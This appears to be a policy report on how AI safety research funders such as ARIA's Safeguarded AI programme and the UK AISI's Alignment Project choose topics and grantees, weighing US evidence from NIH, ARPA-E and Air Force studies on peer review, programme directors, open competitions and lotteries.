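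Suppose an AI system plans which power stations should run tomorrow. It would have to supply a mathematical proof that, according to a detailed model of the grid, the plan keeps the risk of a blackout below an agreed limit. A much simpler program would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed. People would have to trust the model of the grid and the limit, but not the AI system. If the model left out the possibility of gas pipes freezing, there could still be a blackout even though the proof was correct.

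Dalrymple divided the work into three parts: the mathematical tools, the AI system that would use them, and trials in fields such as energy and medicine. ARIA first offered £3.5 million for the tools (ARIA, 2024). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 teams working on the theory behind them, including two researchers with no institutional affiliation. For the AI system, ARIA planned a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a new or existing non-profit. ARIA would first pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

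### How the programme changed course

ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon do much of what the £18 million was meant to achieve, and that he would more likely than not reject every applicant.

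Dalrymple had not considered stopping the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it in a conversation with him and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist. Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools.

ARIA then dropped a planned second call for trials in the physical world and shifted the programme's focus to cybersecurity, although existing projects continued. It explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI progress had disproved the programme's assumption that developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

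In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, writing that governments had become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers, so the programme would instead help society withstand AI-enabled attacks. AI agents would write software and proofs that it has certain security properties. Researchers have already written such software and proofs by hand. In an American defence programme, software with such proofs withstood repeated attacks by expert testers, including when it ran on a helicopter. But the proofs took too much labour for most people to produce them for large systems.

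Ammann also cited a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. This supports Dalrymple's view that general models would soon supply much of what the programme needed, though writing software is easier than proving it safe.

ARIA set aside £20 million for the cybersecurity work. It plans to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to its *Funding opportunities*. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build. The first deadline was 1 July 2026. In early December, ARIA still planned to announce the winners "in the coming months", according to its *Safeguarded AI*, but it was already taking further applications, which it reviews every quarter.

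ARIA's decision to cancel its £18 million grant competition is the strongest case for the programme director model. A committee that had spent a year designing the grant would probably have found it harder to admit that it no longer made sense. ARIA also published its reasons, kept the old thesis online and marked the competition as cancelled, whereas AISI gave no reason for dropping its second round.

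But ARIA says four insiders made the decision, and it mentions no outside reviewer. If Dalrymple had been wrong about how fast AI would improve, nobody outside ARIA could have stopped him. The teams that had spent months preparing proposals lost their chance at the grant because ARIA changed its mind about the topic, and a fair panel could not have prevented that.

### The cases compared

| Case | Chooses topics | Writes the call | Judges proposals | Follows projects | Money and awards |
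|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, CIFAR's programme | The Canadian institute sets broad priorities; applicants propose projects | CIFAR, with advice from its Research Council | The Research Council and outside experts | CIFAR and the Research Council | C$27 million to 2029; 24 projects by March 2026, for slightly over C$4 million |
| Canada, government projects | The government | No grant competition described | No grant competition described | The National Research Council, which carries them out | 13 projects |
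| Singapore Consensus | Eight researchers, after comments from over 100 participants | None | None | None | No fund |
| International Network | Member institutes; Canada and Australia lead on synthetic content | Each country, for its own grants | Each country | Each country | Over $11 million pledged in 2024; amount spent unclear |
| Australia, through the Alignment Project | Mostly AISI | AISI | AISI's staff, then a panel and a board; partners may also score | AISI and its partners | At most £6.4 million |
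| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Center, for tests and guidelines | None | None | None | No grants among the tasks announced in 2025 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | The programme director, with leadership approval | The director | The director, advised by outside experts; the chief executive approves | The director | £59 million to the end of 2027; at least 18 theory teams |

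## What studies of other research funders found about setting topics and choosing grantees

ARIA lets one director choose both topics and teams, while CIFAR puts proposals before a council and outside experts. Both programmes are too young to show which arrangement leads to better research. Economists have more evidence from the United States, where several funders kept years of applications, scores and results. Their studies cover medicine, energy and military technology rather than AI safety, so how well the findings apply to AISI depends on how similar its conditions are to those of the funders studied.

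### What each side expects

The argument for having one team set topics and choose grantees is that it can recognise a good answer, choose projects that fit together and decide quickly. Suppose a theorist proposes to cut the part of a debate that a judge must read from 23 bits to 15. An outside referee might admire the mathematics, but AISI's alignment team would know that the amount of reading isn't the obstacle. The team could also pair a theorem about debate with an experiment that tests whether people meet the theorem's assumptions. It could decide faster because it wouldn't have to find referees and explain the field to them.

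Opponents worry about what happens if the team is wrong. Suppose it believes that better supervision will make AI safe, but the real problem is how training shapes a system's aims. The team asks for proposals on supervision, applicants describe their research as supervision, and the team picks the proposals that fit best. Two years later it has dozens of papers on supervision, which make it look as though the field agrees. Critics can publish objections but can't redirect the money.

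### Do people close to a subject judge it better?

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2013) studied almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score these applications. Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

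Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so simply comparing applicants they had cited with those they hadn't would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore used the fact that permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones. She compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. To measure quality, she matched applications to the resulting papers and counted the papers' citations. She could do this even for rejected applications, because researchers who apply for these large grants have often nearly finished the work and publish it anyway.

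Li found that each additional permanent member of an NIH review panel who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Reviewers were biased towards their own areas, but they were also better at judging the quality of work there. Li estimated that removing the influence of close reviewers would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published study's estimate as around 3%. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

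This supports letting AISI's alignment researchers help judge proposals, but it is weaker support for letting them decide alone. An NIH committee has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, so the others can outvote a reviewer who favours a pet subject. Most of the proposals it reviews also start with the applicants' own ideas. AISI's staff, by contrast, wrote much of the list of topics and then rejected about 700 applications without an outside panel.

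Citations are also a poor way to detect when a whole field overrates an approach, which is the mistake AISI's critics fear most. Researchers in that field will fund the approach and then cite each other's papers on it, and Li's method would count those papers as high quality. The risk is greater in a young field, where most citations come from a small group of researchers.

In a 2016 study that Krisch reported on in *Tough Crowd*, the reviewers who knew a field best often gave the harshest critiques. Someone who has spent years on debate may quickly see why a new protocol will fail. So AISI's researchers did not necessarily favour proposals like their own, and the first awards don't suggest that they did.

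### What programme directors do with their freedom

ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy that funds risky research, comes closest to fully combining the roles of setting topics and choosing grantees. A programme director sets a technical target, runs the competition, recommends the winners and then manages their projects. Outside experts score every proposal, but directors may disregard the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses those scores to compare the directors' choices with the highest-scoring projects.

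The study covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. The scores influenced the directors' choices, with each extra point on the five-point scale raising a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points. But 55% of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015 would not have been funded if proposals had been ranked by average score.

ARPA-E's directors tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers. If one proposal scored 3.5 from all three reviewers and another scored 5, 4 and 1.5, both averaged 3.5, but directors were more likely to fund the one with the 5. They also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the average score.

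Projects that directors had rescued from low average scores did about as well as the rest at producing papers, patent applications and commercial progress. But the sample was only 165 projects, so within the margin of error, the rescued projects could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to produce a paper to 10 points more likely. Projects that ranked badly on their lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so a very critical reviewer may sometimes have seen a real problem. Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

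The study gives some support to the argument about choosing projects that fit together. Directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a range of approaches, which an outside reviewer who reads only a few proposals can't arrange. A programme on electric car batteries, for example, backed new materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. This variety protected the programme if one approach failed, but not if cheaper car batteries were the wrong goal. The outside reviewers couldn't correct that mistake either, because they were scoring proposals that answered the director's question.

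Having many directors, who each leave after a few years, also protects ARPA-E against any one director's mistakes. The proposals in the study came from 33 programmes, so one badly chosen target would have wasted only a small part of the agency's money. AISI had a single alignment fund, and its alignment team wrote much of the list for the whole fund. The ARPA-E results are therefore better evidence for hiring several people with different views and giving each a budget than for giving one team control of everything.

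Outside scientists may also be less cautious than their reputation suggests. Richard Carson and his co-authors ran an experiment in which biomedical researchers chose between projects, and found that the researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. Those who knew the subject best had the strongest preference. Following the researchers' preferences would change the decision for about 10% of projects near the funding cutoff. This suggests that peer review is cautious partly because funders average reviewers' scores. Funders could stop averaging them without handing the decision to one person.

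### Is one team faster?

A funder can save a lot of time by letting its staff decide which proposals to fund. IFP, a think tank that wants American agencies to give programme officers more power, points out that the US National Science Foundation used fast grants to respond to COVID-19 sooner than NIH did. A good virologist on the staff can approve a two-page proposal within a week, before a committee would have met to review it.

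But staff don't always use this freedom. The National Science Foundation once let its officers spend up to 5% of its funds on small exploratory grants without the normal peer review. According to the Good Science Project, an evaluation judged the scheme highly successful at supporting research with transformative results, yet officers spent only about 0.6% of the agency's budget on it. Perhaps they feared blame for a bad choice that no committee had endorsed. ARPA-E's directors have less to fear, because they can't make a career at the agency.

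These examples fit AISI's own record, in which the scheme with 150 outside reviewers had a shorter timetable than the Challenge Fund. A fund that invites hundreds of applications, helps applicants rewrite them and consults a coalition of partners will be slow whoever makes the decision. AISI could use a small fund to support urgent work faster, such as tests of a newly released model, but theoretical work, such as a proof about debate, rarely needs a funding decision within a week.

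### What happens when a funder names the topic

The best evidence on setting topics comes from the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. In the conventional kind, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open kind, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Government experts judged both using the same criteria.

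*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied for an award between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one before. It compared those that scored just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. Winners and losers near the cutoff are so alike that the award is the most likely cause of later differences between them.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
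|---|---|---|
| A military contract outside the small business programme | 11 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Venture capital | 12 points more likely | No effect |
| A patent | 9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| More awards from the same programme | No effect | More likely, though the evidence is weaker |

The open awards did better even though they were a third of the size, about $50,000 compared with $150,000. The size of the effects is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 21 percentage points for military contracts. Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Department of Defense, but the comparison around the cutoff leaves little room for those ties to bias the results.

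To check whether the open competition had simply attracted better companies, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before an open one. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a military contract by 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, winners also produced more and better patents when the topic was less specific. A funder may therefore gain from making its topics less specific, even if it keeps them.

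Government staff picked the winners in both competitions, so the gain came from letting applicants choose the subject. Expert judging, which the Haldane principle protects, is therefore not enough to secure that gain. Even with an entirely independent panel, AISI could have lost most of the benefit the Air Force found if its list of topics had kept the best ideas from reaching the panel.

One request on AISI's list, to remove one factor from the computation that prover-estimator debate requires, was as narrow as a request for new aircraft paint. But the list covered eleven disciplines and AISI also accepted proposals on other subjects, so its call as a whole was much closer to a loose conventional competition than to a strict one.

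Openness may bring a smaller gain in alignment. Howell and colleagues think the open competition worked because companies already had commercial technology that the military didn't know it could use. No one has a similar stock of finished alignment methods. But other fields have ideas that AISI's staff may not know about, such as the statistical tools for rare events that Bei Jiang has a grant to bring into AI research, and the rewinding that cryptographers used in place of debate.

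Success is also harder to recognise in alignment. A military contract shows that somebody with a budget wants the product, but if a mathematician sends AISI a new theory of how AI systems form goals, there may be no buyer to show whether it is useful. An open competition in alignment therefore depends more on its judges.

Companies that won conventional awards became more likely to win further awards from the same programme, but no more likely to sell to the rest of the military. They may have learned to serve the people who wrote the topics. If AISI holds more rounds, its grantees could do the same, and having many repeat winners would then be a poor sign of progress.

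### Moving researchers, or only their proposals

A funder that names a topic also has to persuade people to work on it. The economist Kyle Myers measured how hard this is from scientists' responses when NIH invited applications on particular subjects. In the abstract of an early version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the money, or an extra $1 million a year. A summary by the advocacy group ACSH gives an example of a small move, in which a researcher switches to a vaccine for a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach.

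When deciding whether to apply for funding, scientists respond far more to the subject than to the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose past work was closest to a funding call had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile of closeness. A call therefore mostly attracts scientists who already work on similar subjects.

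However, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost of directed funding. In the early version, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. Neither version gives a funder much reason to think that naming topics is always better or always worse.

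AISI wanted to bring in people who had never worked on safety, so the difficulty of switching fields is a serious obstacle. Its alignment team made switching easier by stating its questions in the terms of established fields, so a complexity theorist can keep the same tools, journals and colleagues. Theorists also don't have to replace a laboratory, so they can probably switch more easily than the biologists Myers studied. But a researcher who changes so little may never learn enough about AI to notice that the question is the wrong one.

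Researchers who change topics for a grant may not stay on the new topic. According to ACSH, a weak source for this, many of the NIH researchers returned to their earlier interests when the grant ended. The Alignment Project clearly faces the same risk, because its first grantees can't apply to a second round.

Changing a proposal is much easier than changing a research career. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, researchers in several countries described fitting their topics and methods to what they thought a funder wanted. Some feared this made science less diverse. One described large proposals that bring in money, a small part of which funds the research the scientist actually cares about.

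Applicants interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* "played the game" by finishing much of the research before applying, because they believed the funder wanted proof that it would work. AISI's rule that every proposal must be feasible creates a similar incentive to propose theorems that the applicant has already partly proved.

Interviews like these can't show how common tailoring is, or how much good research it displaces. But together with Myers's results, they suggest that a funder will overestimate its influence. If describing a project in AISI's terms takes an afternoon and taking up a new subject takes several years, many applicants will redescribe the project they already have. AISI would then see 800 applications that seem to accept its view of the problem, including some from people who think that view is mistaken.

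Having several funders reduces the pressure on researchers to disguise unusual ideas, but only if the funders want different things. A researcher who can take such an idea to Coefficient Giving or CIFAR has less reason to disguise it for AISI. If all three consult the same few experts, the researcher will write the same cautious proposal for each.

### Remedies and their costs

None of these American studies directly compares using one team to set topics and pick winners against splitting the work between two teams. The Air Force changed the topics but kept its judges, and ARPA-E's directors did both jobs. The studies are more useful for choosing between particular safeguards, some of which AISI already had.

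| Remedy | The Alignment Project's first round | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judges | For full proposals, because Research Sponsors did not sit on the panel; AISI's staff drew up the shortlist | Reviewers' time, in a field with few experts |
| Recusals | AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest, but published no record of who withdrew | The best-informed reviewers may have to leave |
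| Published scores | None published | Embarrassment for applicants, and less frank reviews |
| A share of money for open topics | No reserved share, but AISI accepted topics outside its list | Projects are harder to compare and may not fit together |
| A second funder with its own agenda | In part: partners could use their own criteria, and CIFAR funded projects through its own programme | Researchers may have to apply several times |
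| A lottery among sound proposals | None announced | Luck can leave gaps between projects |

Large-scale peer review is expensive. *Research Funding* (2016), an article in favour of lotteries, reports that NIH's review centre spends $110 million a year to have more than 24,000 scientists assess about 75,000 applications. That is nearly $1,500 per application, not counting the time applicants spend writing.

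AISI's problem is finding enough qualified reviewers. Getting three reviews for each of the 101 full proposals would take about 60 reviewers reading five proposals each, and there may not be 60 independent alignment experts who haven't applied for the funding. But AISI could divide the work between two groups. Complexity theorists with no knowledge of AI can judge whether a proof is likely to work, and a smaller group of safety researchers can judge whether it would matter. Li's results suggest that AISI's own staff should be in the smaller group, as long as they don't control it.

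Evaluators can also be swayed by each other's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. If panel members read each other's scores before settling on their own, one sceptic could cause an unusual proposal to be rejected. The Air Force avoids this by having evaluators score each proposal independently.

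A strict rule barring anyone with a connection to an applicant would exclude many experienced reviewers in alignment, where most experienced people have worked with each other. The loss there would probably be larger than the 3% Li found, because NIH can replace a reviewer who steps aside far more easily than AISI can. A sensible compromise is to let a connected expert answer factual questions about a proposal but not score it. When a director has a conflict, ARPA-E goes further and, like ARIA, gives the proposal to another director. Publishing a list of who withdrew from which decision takes almost no effort.

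Published scores would help outsiders check whether AISI followed its panel's advice, but they would also embarrass applicants who did badly. NIH and the Air Force keep their scores secret. AISI could embarrass applicants less by giving researchers the kind of access ARPA-E gave Goldstein and Kearney, who worked with its scores on its premises and removed identifying details before taking the data away. AISI would need to keep good records for this to work. The Air Force accidentally destroyed several years of its evaluation data in 2016, and NIH routinely destroys individual reviewers' scores.

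Even with full access, one round of the Alignment Project would be too small to settle much. If half of the 41 rejected finalists later published an important result, about 70% of the 60 winners would have to do the same before anyone could be fairly confident that the difference wasn't luck.

Reserving a share of funding for open topics is the remedy with the strongest evidence, because Howell and colleagues tested it directly. In the program they studied, the Air Force has been aiming to spend 80% of the budget on open competitions and 20% on conventional ones. AISI might reasonably start with 20% for open topics. Out of £27 million, that would be £5.4 million, enough for 12 projects at £450,000 each.

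Reserving a share of funding for unexpected ideas would go further than AISI's promise to consider other topics, because those ideas would compete with each other instead of with proposals that match AISI's list. ARPA-E holds an open competition every three years alongside its directors' programmes. Executive Gov quoted an agency official, Gerbi, as saying that the open competition helps the agency discover "areas that we had no idea existed".

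Additional funders help a good but unusual proposal more when they disagree with one another. If the proposal has a 10% chance with any one funder, applying to three who judge it independently raises its chance of winning at least one grant to about 27%. If all three judge it the same way, the chance stays at 10%. Alignment funders may not disagree enough, because former members of AISI's alignment team help run Resolution, and Yoshua Bengio has advised or led several of the other bodies.

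The Alignment Project's partners could have supplied some of that disagreement, since each was free to use its own criteria. AISI could encourage more of it by letting every partner fund one project that the others dislike. IFP recommends a similar "golden ticket" within review panels, which gives a single reviewer more power to back a favourite. The drawback would be a few projects that most experts consider bad, and the experts would probably be right about most of them.

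AISI and its partners had kept open the option of a partial lottery for the systemic safety grants, and research on NIH gives the idea some support. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a study by Arturo Casadevall and colleagues found that among NIH grants ranked in the top 20%, the best-ranked projects were hardly more likely to lead to highly cited research than those near the bottom. But reviewers could separate the top 20% from proposals in the lower half.

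Some evidence supports using peer review scores to choose grantees. *Does peer review choose the best science?* analysed 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. As Goldstein and Kearney summarise it, better scores explained some of the differences in later publications and citations. A funder that drew every winner at random would ignore that information, but it could use some of it by funding the clear favourites and drawing lots only among the proposals near the cutoff.

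With 101 finalists and money for 60, AISI's panel could have chosen 40 outright, rejected 20, and picked the last 20 winners by lottery from the remaining 41. This would have reduced the influence of slight preferences for debate as a research topic or for famous applicants, but it would not have helped the 700 proposals that never reached the panel.

AISI's staff could test their first-stage screening by picking 20 of their rejections at random and adding them to the shortlist, without telling the panel which ones they were. Those applicants would have to write full proposals and receive the same help as everyone else, and the panel would have about a fifth more to read. The staff are probably good at screening if the panel likes only one of the 20, but they have been turning away a lot of good research if it likes ten.
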